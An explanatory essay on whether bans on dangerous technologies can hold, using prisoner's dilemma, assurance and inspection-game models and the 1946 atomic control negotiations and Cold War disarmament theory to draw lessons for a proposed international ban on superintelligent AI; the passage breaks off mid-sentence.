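# Can a dangerous technology be prevented by prohibition? Nuclear disarmament and research on artificial general intelligence

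## The argument as a choice between two rivals

Prohibiting a technology means forbidding people, by law or treaty, to make it, keep it or research it, rather than regulating how they use it. Most states have renounced biological, chemical and nuclear weapons by treaty, and some scientists and campaigners now want a similar ban on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An old objection to all such bans is that whoever still has the technology after everyone else has given it up gains a decisive advantage, so nobody will really give it up. Diplomats faced this problem in 1946 in the first plans for international control of atomic energy, and later writers applied the objection to AI.

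A ban on AI could be broad or narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research institute RAND, instead defines AGI as AI that can replace human thought on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Most current proposals for a ban refer to ASI rather than AGI.

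In numbered steps, the argument against prohibition runs as follows.

1. The technology gives its holder power over those who lack it.
2. A sole holder gains most, so the prize is largest for a party that still has the technology when its rivals have given it up.
3. No party can fully check whether the others comply.
4. Each party therefore keeps some of the technology back, or goes on building it in secret, and the ban fails.

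The last-to-disarm incentive is the advantage that a party expects from being the sole holder. Its size is disputed for AI. According to Abraham and colleagues, the first country to reach AGI could plausibly win influence over technical standards, new markets, diplomatic leverage and military advantage. Some advocates of a ban on ASI deny that there is anything to win. They argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that the technology would kill everyone, including its makers, so no government that understood the danger would want to rush ahead. If they are right, the two-rival argument fails regardless of whether inspection is possible, but only for governments that share their belief.

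The premise about checking concerns verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Nuclear inspectors look for warheads and the material to make them. Inspectors of an AI agreement would probably look first at compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which can be measured in arithmetic operations or chips. Inspectors hope to catch a breakout, a party's secret or open move to build or resume what the agreement forbids. Other parties can respond to a breakout with sanctions, which are penalties short of war, such as trade bans or the denial of technology.

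No world government exists to enforce a prohibition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, observes that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several US allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and that nobody can force them to.

Even if the first three steps are all true, the conclusion does not follow. A sole holder may be better off than it would be in an arms race, yet worse off than it would be if everyone had disarmed. Inspectors who miss some cheats may also catch enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Whether a ban must fail therefore depends on how the parties rank the possible outcomes and on what a party can expect if it cheats.

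### Giving up a weapon and not building one

Disarmament means giving up a technology that exists, while abstention means not building one that doesn't exist yet. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 calls for both, but to unequal degrees. A speaker in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes the bargain as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while the rest of the world goes without them and gets civilian nuclear power in return. A ban on ASI would require abstention, since nobody has built ASI.

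The difference affects how soon a state gains from cheating. A state that hides ten warheads while its rivals scrap theirs has an advantage as soon as the last rival finishes. A state that breaks a promise not to build a weapon gains nothing until it has built one, which takes time and may leave traces. Abstention can therefore leave the other parties a longer response window, the time between the discovery of a breakout and the moment when it becomes decisive.

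But abstainers also have to guess what they are forgoing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) recalls the American dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had built one and its power was still a matter of argument. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got there first. A long response window does little to reassure a government that believes it would have no time to respond.

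### When arming always pays

In the simplest model of the problem, two rivals each decide once whether to arm or disarm, without knowing what the other will do. The political scientist Zagare, in *Game Theory*, ranks the outcomes for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A side gets 4 if it alone arms, 3 if both disarm, 2 if both arm, and 1 if it alone disarms. The first number in each cell is for side one and the second is for side two.

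| Prisoner's dilemma | Side two disarms | Side two arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Side one disarms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Side one arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If side two disarms, side one gets 3 by disarming too and 4 by arming. If side two arms, side one gets 1 by disarming and 2 by arming. Arming is better in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. Side two reasons the same way, so both arm and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had disarmed. A side that disarmed alone would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual arming is therefore a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and it is the only one in this table.

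This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would rather that neither armed than that both did. Neither side has to be stupid or malicious to arm. Trust does not help, because a side that was certain its rival would disarm would still do better by arming, which would give it a payoff of 4.

Philosophers who write about nuclear weapons distinguish this disarmament dilemma from the dilemma of deterrence. Deterrence requires a state to intend a retaliation that it might have no good reason to carry out once deterrence had failed, so the conflict is between an intention and a possible act. The disarmament dilemma is a conflict between an act and its outcome, because each side takes the step that is best for it, and the two steps together leave both worse off.

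A third rival does not change the result. In a model of three states, Zagare gives each state a payoff of 1 if all cooperate, 0 if all arm, and −1/3 if it cooperates while the other two arm. A state raises its own payoff by 1/3 by arming, whatever the other two do.

Repetition changes the result. Suppose that the two sides play the same table round after round and that a cheat faces an armed rival in every later round. Cheating then yields 4 once and 2 in each later round, while compliance yields 3 every round. The cheat gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so compliance is at least as good if the cheat expects an average of one or more later rounds. This is the case when every round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another. Jervis accordingly treats a prisoner's dilemma that repeats without a known end much like a game in which both sides want to cooperate. This reasoning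 fails for arms control if a breakout is "decisive", as in the original argument, because there are then no later rounds in which to punish it and the single table applies again.

### When disarming pays if the other side can be trusted

Now swap the 4 and the 3, so that each side likes joint disarmament best and being the lone armed side second best.

| Assurance game | Side two disarms | Side two arms |
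|---|---|---|
| **Side one disarms** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Side one arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Arming no longer dominates. If side two disarms, side one gets 4 by disarming and only 3 by arming. If side two arms, side one gets 2 by arming and only 1 by disarming. The table has two Nash equilibria, joint disarmament and joint armament, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis describes disarmament as the international counterpart of the stag.

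Zagare's numbers only rank the outcomes, but if we treat them as amounts, we can calculate how much trust disarming requires. Let p be side one's estimate of the chance that side two will disarm. Side one's expected payoff is then 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p if it disarms and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it arms. Disarming is therefore at least as good as arming when p is at least 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2p for disarming and 2 + 2p for arming, so arming is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

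The 50% figure depends on the payoffs. If S is what a side loses by disarming alone instead of matching an armed rival (here 2 − 1), and G is what it gains by joining a disarmed rival instead of staying armed alone (here 4 − 3), the required trust is S/(S + G). If disarming alone means conquest, and its payoff falls from 1 to −7, then S is 9 and a government needs to be 90% sure that its rival will disarm before it does so itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calls such levels "minimum trust thresholds" and treats the assurance game as easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, because anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game.

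Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited (S in this formula) drives states apart more than anything else. In laboratory stag hunts, according to an essay on the website E-International Relations, people cooperate more when they would lose little by cooperating alone, while a larger joint reward has little effect by itself. Experiments with small stakes are weak evidence about governments, but these results support his view and suggest that protection against betrayal will persuade a frightened state more than promises of a better world.

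Assurance is harder when more states are involved. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so each must rely on eight others. If a single holdout would spoil the bargain, and a government gives each of the other eight an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all eight comply is only 43%. To reach even the 50% in the simple table, the government would need to give each state about a 92% chance of complying.

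### Disarming last and never disarming

A government that wants to disarm last is in an assurance game. It would like a world without the weapon but does not want to give it up while rivals still have it. A government that wants never to disarm, even after all its rivals have done so, is in a prisoner's dilemma. People who argue that prohibitions cannot work often confuse the two, concluding from a government's refusal to disarm first that it would never disarm.

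The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game have different outcomes when the sides move in turn and can see each other's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, if side one disarms first, side two keeps its weapons, because being the only armed side is worth 4 to it and joint disarmament is worth 3. Side one foresees this and stays armed. In the assurance game, side two follows side one in disarming, because joint disarmament is the outcome worth 4. If each side knows that the other ranks the outcomes this way, it hardly matters who disarms last. Doubt about the other side's ranking keeps them armed. Governments have reason for this doubt, since one that hoped to keep the weapon for itself would also promise to disarm as soon as the others had.

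An arms race doesn't show which game the rivals are in. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) used a survey of the United States Senate and of stand-ins for the Soviet elite to argue that the superpowers faced a "perceptual dilemma". *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) gives a fuller definition, in which both sides prefer mutual reductions to any other outcome and fear disarming alone, but each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. Each side therefore sets p near zero and arms, which confirms the other's belief and looks from outside exactly like a prisoner's dilemma.

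The evidence for it has limits. Stand-ins for the Politburo may not have shared its preferences, and the later study relied partly on Australian and Israeli legislators, who could only estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted. Politicians also have a reason to sound peaceful. Plous granted in 1993 that superpower preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

Analysts can also miss the assurance game by failing to consider that both sides might hold back. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

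Some governments may fit neither table. The E-International Relations essay describes "deadlock", in which both sides prefer joint armament to joint disarmament, perhaps because the weapon preserves their rank as great powers. Inspection cannot help in that case because the two sides share no aim that it could protect. Even a true assurance game may not last. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that trusts its rival today may still want protection against its rival's next government.

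Writers on AI disagree over the same question. Abraham and colleagues model the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents a race to ASI as an assurance game, which it calls a "trust dilemma". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### How likely detection must be

In an assurance game, inspectors mainly reassure the parties, which raises p. In a prisoner's dilemma they have to deter violations, and we can calculate how effective they must be to do so. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the standard tool, the inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The American arms control agency commissioned early studies of this kind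 in the 1960s.

A bus passenger faces the same choice on a small scale. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks in Munich. A passenger has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough.

For a treaty, let compliance count as zero. Let B be what a party gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the others detect the cheating in time, and q the chance that they do. A cheat can expect (1 − q)B − qL. Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means:

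q ≥ B/(B + L)

Avenhaus derives the same condition in terms of the chance that cheating goes unnoticed. If L = 5 and B = 10, the chance of timely detection must be at least 10/15, or 67%. If B rises to 95, it must be at least 95/100, or 95%. Inspectors therefore have to be better when the prize is bigger, and nearly perfect when it is far larger than any penalty. Heavier penalties lower the required chance of detection, so if L also rises to 95, 50% is enough.

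The formula also fits the earlier tables. In the prisoner's dilemma a successful cheat gets 4 instead of 3, so B is 1. If the only penalty is that the rival arms again, the cheat ends with 2 instead of 3, so L is 1 and the required chance is 50%. In the assurance game B is negative, because a sole holder does worse than it would if both sides were disarmed, so there is nothing to deter.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* introduces a "critical time", the longest that a violation may go undetected before the agreement misses its purpose. Only detection within that time counts toward q. If inspectors find 90% of breakouts but only 70% of those early enough for anyone to respond, q is 63%, which is too low even for B = 10. And if other governments learn of a breakout but do nothing, L is zero, so even certain detection gives a cheat no reason to stop.

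False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a party that expects to be accused even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. If a false alarm causes it a loss of F and occurs with probability α, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to (B + αF)/(B + L). For B = 10, L = 5, F = 2 and an even chance of a false alarm, it rises from 67% to 73%.

Avenhaus also finds that if inspectors expect honesty and are harmed by false alarms, they would rather not inspect, and once they stop, states can again gain by cheating. He proposes that inspectors commit to a scheme in advance and announce it credibly. Officials have complained to him and his colleagues that such models treat a state that has ratified a treaty as a possible cheat. He answers that nobody can show that compliance is in a state's interest without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

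Jervis adds that parties can make B smaller by breaking one large bargain into many small ones. Each step then exposes them to only a small loss, and they can see whether the others have kept their word before taking the next. This approach suits arsenals, which governments can cut in stages, but it suits abstention less well if the forbidden technology gives little advantage until it works and a large one once it does.

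Later evidence from both fields bears on what a rival that cheats would gain, what it would lose, and how likely the others are to find out in time. For nuclear weapons, decades of inspections and sanctions give some idea of the loss and the odds of detection. For AGI, the gain is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how far ahead a secret developer could get and how long it could keep that lead.

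## 1945 to 1949: the atomic control plans and the dispute over who disarms first

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so a ban would have required the Americans to give theirs up and other countries not to build any. Governments agreed on the aim of eliminating atomic weapons, at least on paper. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946. The Assembly asked the commission to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, with inspection and other safeguards to protect states that complied. The commission was to work in stages, and each stage had to build enough confidence for the next to begin.

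Nobody had settled what the stages would be. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the plans of these years for lessons about later technologies such as AI. They found that American officials were already revising the order of the stages in 1945. In November, Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, proposed that nations first share basic science and then accept inspection, and that the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses last. A month later the State Department changed his plan so that a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

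### An authority that owns the dangerous plants

Five consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson wrote the first detailed American plan for international control of atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Historians call their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which nations promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise.

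Their main objection was that producing atomic power and making bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. Inspection would also take enormous numbers of people, and the consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. Able people would not want such a job, and inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were watching. Each government's suspicion that its neighbours were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

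The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything they considered "dangerous", which meant mining uranium and thorium, producing plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, and researching atomic explosives. Nations could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors and some power reactors.

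Ownership by the Authority would make violations easier to identify. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a national mine must still trace where the ore goes. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." In the inspection game, this raises the chance of detection and reduces false alarms, because no national mine would be legal. It also lengthens the response window, because inspectors can raise the alarm when someone opens a mine, long before anyone has a bomb.

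The scheme relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Geologists knew of rich deposits of it in only a few places. The consultants admitted that control would have been much harder if clay or iron could do the same.

The Authority's ownership of the plants could not stop a government from seizing those on its own soil. The consultants thought any United Nations guard would be little more than a token, so they wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could respond by using similar plants at home. Because rivals could match a seizure, this arrangement reduced the gain from cheating rather than raising the chance of detection. The drawback was that countries without bomb-making plants would acquire some.

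Two parts of the design were weaker than they looked. The consultants counted some power reactors as safe because their fuel would be "denatured", or treated so that it could not readily be made into explosives. They estimated that a government diverting this fuel would need two or three years to make a few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, though experts then believed it was. The consultants also suggested that if the Authority suspected a hidden site it had no right to enter, it should take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government for access. They did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

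The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left the order of the transition to diplomats. It argued that the timing might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. It did promise American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the effort collapsed at any point. In the covering letter, Acheson's committee declined to set a date for the United States to stop making bombs.

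### The Baruch Plan: controls first, bombs last

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to conservatives in Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the commission on 14 June, kept the Authority and added punishment. He left the exact stages to the treaty, but the order was clear:

1. During the talks, the United States releases enough information for other delegations to understand its proposals.
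2. States ratify the treaty and create the Authority. The United States and other members give it the further information that it needs to begin work.
3. As one of its earliest tasks, the Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
4. The Authority takes charge of the dangerous plants and spreads them around the world, while the United States hands over its own activities step by step.
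5. Once the controls work and the treaty provides for punishment, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has. By then the Authority also has full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Baruch argued that the United States should give up its bombs last because a country about to surrender a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". Earlier renunciations without guarantees had failed, and he thought nobody would believe in another.

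Baruch also wanted penalties for illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its staff, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, even one against itself. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought that left too little time for a long debate.

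The veto became the main dispute between Baruch and the Soviet Union, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that it mattered much. If the agreement broke down, the only real sanction against a great power would be the threat of war, and a veto at the United Nations could not remove that threat. Abolishing the veto would have raised the expected penalty for cheating only if other states were willing to fight.

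### The Soviet proposal: bombs first, controls afterwards

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a three-page text, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). According to Zaidi and Dafoe's summary, the parties would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the agreement, and the veto would remain. Gromyko proposed no international ownership of mines or plants.

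A press report from July 1946, *Soviet's Proposal*, gives part of his case. He asked why any country should stockpile bombs if every country agreed to use atomic energy only for the good of mankind. He thought a ban would itself improve relations between states. Van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and on explosive projectiles.

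At the end of July, Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment entirely to national courts. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed committee meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. This concession was limited, since the Soviet Union could have vetoed sanctions against itself. He added that the Americans exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee security. Barnard and colleagues also thought inspection inadequate by itself, but they had concluded that nations should give up their dangerous plants, whereas Gromyko wanted nations to keep the plants and trust one another.

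### What each side would have held

The table shows what each government would have had at each point if both had followed the plan.

| Order and stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Baruch:** talks and treaty | Bombs, bomb plants, most technical secrets | A secret programme, uranium deposits unknown to outsiders |
| **Baruch:** survey of raw materials | Bombs and bomb plants | No bombs, and deposits open to foreign geologists |
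| **Baruch:** Authority runs plants in several countries | Bombs, until the controls work | No bombs, some of the Authority's plants on its soil |
| **Baruch:** plan complete | No bombs, some of the Authority's plants, people who have built bombs | No bombs, some of the Authority's plants |
| **Gromyko:** treaty takes effect | Bombs for up to three months | A secret programme |
| **Gromyko:** three months later | No bombs, but its own plants and experienced staff | A programme that outsiders have not yet inspected, and the larger army in Europe |
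| **Gromyko:** controls begin | The same, with a veto over sanctions | The same, with a veto over sanctions |

The order of steps in Baruch's plan left the Soviet Union exposed partway through. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking for information on both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped after the survey, kept its bombs and known much more about its rival. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* attacked the same feature, asking why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process.

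The survey also carried a military risk for the Soviet Union. American planners in the late 1940s knew so little about Soviet industry that they struggled to choose targets, so information about Soviet sites would have helped them plan an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Arnold, Spaatz and LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Truman's government did not follow this advice and lacked the forces and public support to do so, but a Soviet leader deciding whether to admit foreign geologists could hardly rely on that.

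The sequence Gromyko proposed would have left the United States exposed almost at once. It had sent most of its wartime army home, and its leaders saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union still had 175 divisions after its own demobilisation, while Western countries had about 775,000 soldiers in continental Europe. American engineers could have built new bombs sooner than Soviet engineers could have built their first, but only if Washington learned in time that it needed them. The sequence was also risky for the Soviet Union, because the United States kept the size of its stockpile secret. Without thorough inspection, Moscow could not have known whether the Americans had destroyed every bomb.

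Jervis's remedy of small steps works best when both sides can give up similar things at similar times. In 1946 the Americans had bombs, which they could scrap in batches and rebuild if the agreement failed. The main Soviet asset was secrecy, and the Soviet government could not hide a uranium deposit again once foreigners had mapped it.

The Americans also could not take back the information they would have to disclose for the opening talks, which Acheson's committee estimated might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. Still, the Americans had planned a large imbalance in their own favour. Barnard and colleagues promised American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed, and *Pravda* objected to exactly that.

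### The vote and the Soviet bomb

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, the abstentions amounted to a rejection. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the Soviet Union justified its abstention by saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The plan did prohibit it in the final stage, but the Americans could have gone on making bombs until then. Debate continued into 1948 with little purpose.

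The Soviet Union had begun work on a bomb before the vote. Stalin had committed fully to building one after August 1945, and in 1946 his engineers were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale. They tested a bomb in August 1949, three years and five months after the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The test surprised most American planners, although some officials had made good forecasts. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and his colleague James Conant expected in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. By 1946 many of their colleagues were more confident. Acheson's committee doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could build a bomb within five years. General Groves, a committee member who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet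 Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore. American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A government has less reason to bargain if it expects its monopoly to last ten years rather than three.

The American monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is only weak evidence against the claim that a sole holder gains a decisive advantage. The monopoly did not prevent a rival bomb, and James Byrnes, the secretary of state, turned to international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, too few for a reliable knockout blow, and its public was tired of war. Those who called the bomb "the winning weapon" may have been reluctant to give it up even if they were wrong about its value at the time.

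### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail. The evidence for insincerity is strong, particularly on the Soviet side. Historians think that Stalin was unlikely to accept any international control, and that he expected to catch up with the Americans or make up for their bombs with larger conventional forces. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Gromyko had a reputation to protect, but documents from the time support his account. The Digital Archive's collection of Soviet papers, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

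American support was shallow too. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if the United States did not have to compromise substantially. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946, around the time of Baruch's speech, the administration had lost any hope it had for control and was negotiating for propaganda. Its delegates tried to ensure that the Soviet Union would take the blame. The consultants seem to have been sincere, and the American government may have meant its offer more seriously in March than in December.

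Mistrust made matters worse, as the two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet atomic spies. If the historians are right that Stalin preferred two atomic powers to none, no guarantee from Washington would have changed his decision. Better guarantees might have rescued the negotiations if both governments had wanted a world without the bomb and had only doubted each other, a situation known as an assurance game.

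Secrecy was harder to resolve than the timetable. In January 1952 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls begin at the same time, but the two sides, both of which had bombs by then, still disagreed about how intrusive inspections could be. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. Later theorists of arms control treat this dilemma as a general one. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and openness might have weakened his regime as well as helped American bombers. The Americans also had secrets, including the small size of their arsenal and their attempt to buy up the world's best uranium.

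The failure of 1946 is therefore weak evidence about whether a ban can hold between governments that want one, because at least one of the two main governments probably did not. It does show that sincere governments would have needed a fairer sequence of disarmament than either side offered. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking could have saved the talks, and suggest that success would have required something like equal forces on both sides, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or a different Soviet leader. They are also struck that officials of the only atomic power, shocked by a terrible war and a weapon that had destroyed two cities, seriously considered giving up their monopoly.

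One episode is weak evidence for general rules, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay that covers a later book by Zaidi, describes a second case, in which campaigners tried and failed to put aircraft under international control.

Zaidi and Dafoe expect verification to be harder for AI. Governments ran the early atomic programmes, and the consultants could focus controls on a single material, uranium, with little disruption to the rest of industry. Private companies develop most AI, and businesses around the world already depend on it.

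## Since 1960: why the last weapons are the hardest to give up

The plans of 1946 dealt with a few bombs in one country. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear explosives to destroy the other several times over. Theorists began to ask whether the two could disarm in stages, and what would happen as they approached zero. Several concluded that the early cuts would be fairly safe and the last ones dangerous, because a small secret stockpile matters more when rivals have few weapons of their own.

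### Twenty hidden warheads

Suppose two rivals agree to the same limit on nuclear warheads, and one secretly keeps 20 more than the limit.

| Agreed limit for each side | What the cheat really has | The cheat's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,520 | About 1% |
| 100 | 120 | 20% |
| 20 | 40 | 100% |
| 0 | 20 | A monopoly |

If a treaty allows each side 1,500 warheads, the honest side has little reason to worry about 20 hidden ones. If it allows 100, the same 20 add a fifth to the threat the honest side faces, though it could probably still retaliate. If it allows none, the honest side could not retaliate. In the inspection game, the gain from undetected cheating therefore grows as the limit falls, and deterring it requires a higher chance of detection.

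The American economist Thomas Schelling thought that arms races might be more violent if they started from low levels, because an advantage would then be easier to get. Writing in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, he gave the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans had stayed fairly calm when the Soviet Union launched it in 1957. Schelling thought this was because the existing arsenal was so large that no single new achievement seemed likely to upset the balance.

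### Wiesner's curve

Inspectors therefore have to be more thorough as arsenals shrink. Analysts call this relation Wiesner's curve, after Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a presidential science adviser, who described it in the same issue of Daedalus. The curve plots the thoroughness of inspection against the size of the permitted arsenals, and it climbs as the arsenals approach zero. Wiesner thought this would let two governments begin with modest cuts and modest inspection, then move to smaller forces as they came to trust the inspectors.

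His example gave each side 200 missiles in underground concrete silos. He calculated that an attacker whose missiles had a typical error of one mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to 10. A country that cheated would have to add 800 secret missiles to its legal 200, and inspectors could detect that fairly easily. Wiesner warned that such results depend heavily on guesses about accuracy.

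His ratio of five attacking missiles to each silo gives a rough estimate of how many missiles a cheat would have to hide. If each side may keep N missiles, a cheat needs 5N to disarm its rival, so it must hide 4N. That is 400 missiles when N is 100, 80 when N is 20, and 20 when N is 5. If the limit is zero, a side that hides one missile is the only one armed.

Wiesner reported an estimate that checking past production from physical evidence could leave 50 to 500 large nuclear weapons unaccounted for. If a cheat had a missile for each of them, 4N would have to be at least 500 in the worse case, or 125 missiles a side, and at least 50 in the better case, or 13 a side. Improved accounting would therefore allow much deeper cuts, but never to zero. The real minimum is higher, because if 5% of missiles survive an attack, a side with 200 has 10 left but a side with 13 has fewer than one. More accurate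 missiles also raise the minimum, since an attacker needs fewer for each silo and so has less to hide.

Wiesner still hoped for eventual total disarmament under an international security system, but he wanted states to keep a small nuclear deterrent until they had confidence in inspection. He worried more about hidden old stockpiles than about new production, because he thought a cheating state could secretly make or divert enough material for only a very few bombs a year. States that have never built a forbidden weapon have no old stock to hide, so this part of the problem applies to disarmament but not to abstention.

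### Cutting in step

Each superpower feared being vulnerable while it disarmed. The Soviet government still relied on secrecy for protection, so it wanted substantial disarmament before it admitted many inspectors. Western governments feared hidden Soviet forces and wanted nearly perfect inspection first. In his Daedalus essay, Wiesner proposed phasing in disarmament and inspection together, using a scheme by the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn. Each country would declare its forces at the start. At every stage, both sides would cut their weapons, and inspectors would choose a part of each country unpredictably and search it thoroughly. The stages would continue until inspectors had covered the whole territory.

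Sohn's scheme would have exposed the Soviet Union less than the Baruch Plan, and it would also have caught a large violation early. Suppose a country has ten zones, and inspectors open two of them and always find what is there. If the country has hidden missiles in three zones, the chance of finding some is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or 53%. If it has hidden everything in one zone, the chance is only 20%. Random searches are therefore good at ruling out a large secret force but poor at finding the last 20 warheads. Wiesner hoped that "psychological inspection", by which he meant rewards for informants, questioning of key staff and even lie detectors, would help find those.

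East and West also disagreed about how to keep the peace after disarmament was complete. Western governments wanted an international military force in place before national forces disappeared, since one state might otherwise rebuild nuclear weapons before the rest could react. The Soviet government expected other states to detect any large build-up in time to counter it. Careful phasing of the cuts could not settle this disagreement over whether states would have enough time to respond.

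### Inspection that exposes a state to attack

If inspection has to be nearly perfect, governments must give inspectors extensive access to their territory. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments refuse this access because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating does not explain the refusal by itself, according to the paper, because a government can prove its compliance by giving others enough access.

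Their model has two states. B can arm, and A can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. They can avoid these costs through a deal in which B does not arm and A offers it better terms in whatever they are quarrelling about. The deal must be transparent enough for A to detect cheating and secure enough for B to risk being inspected. If we leave out the discount for later payoffs, the condition for B not to cheat in secret is:

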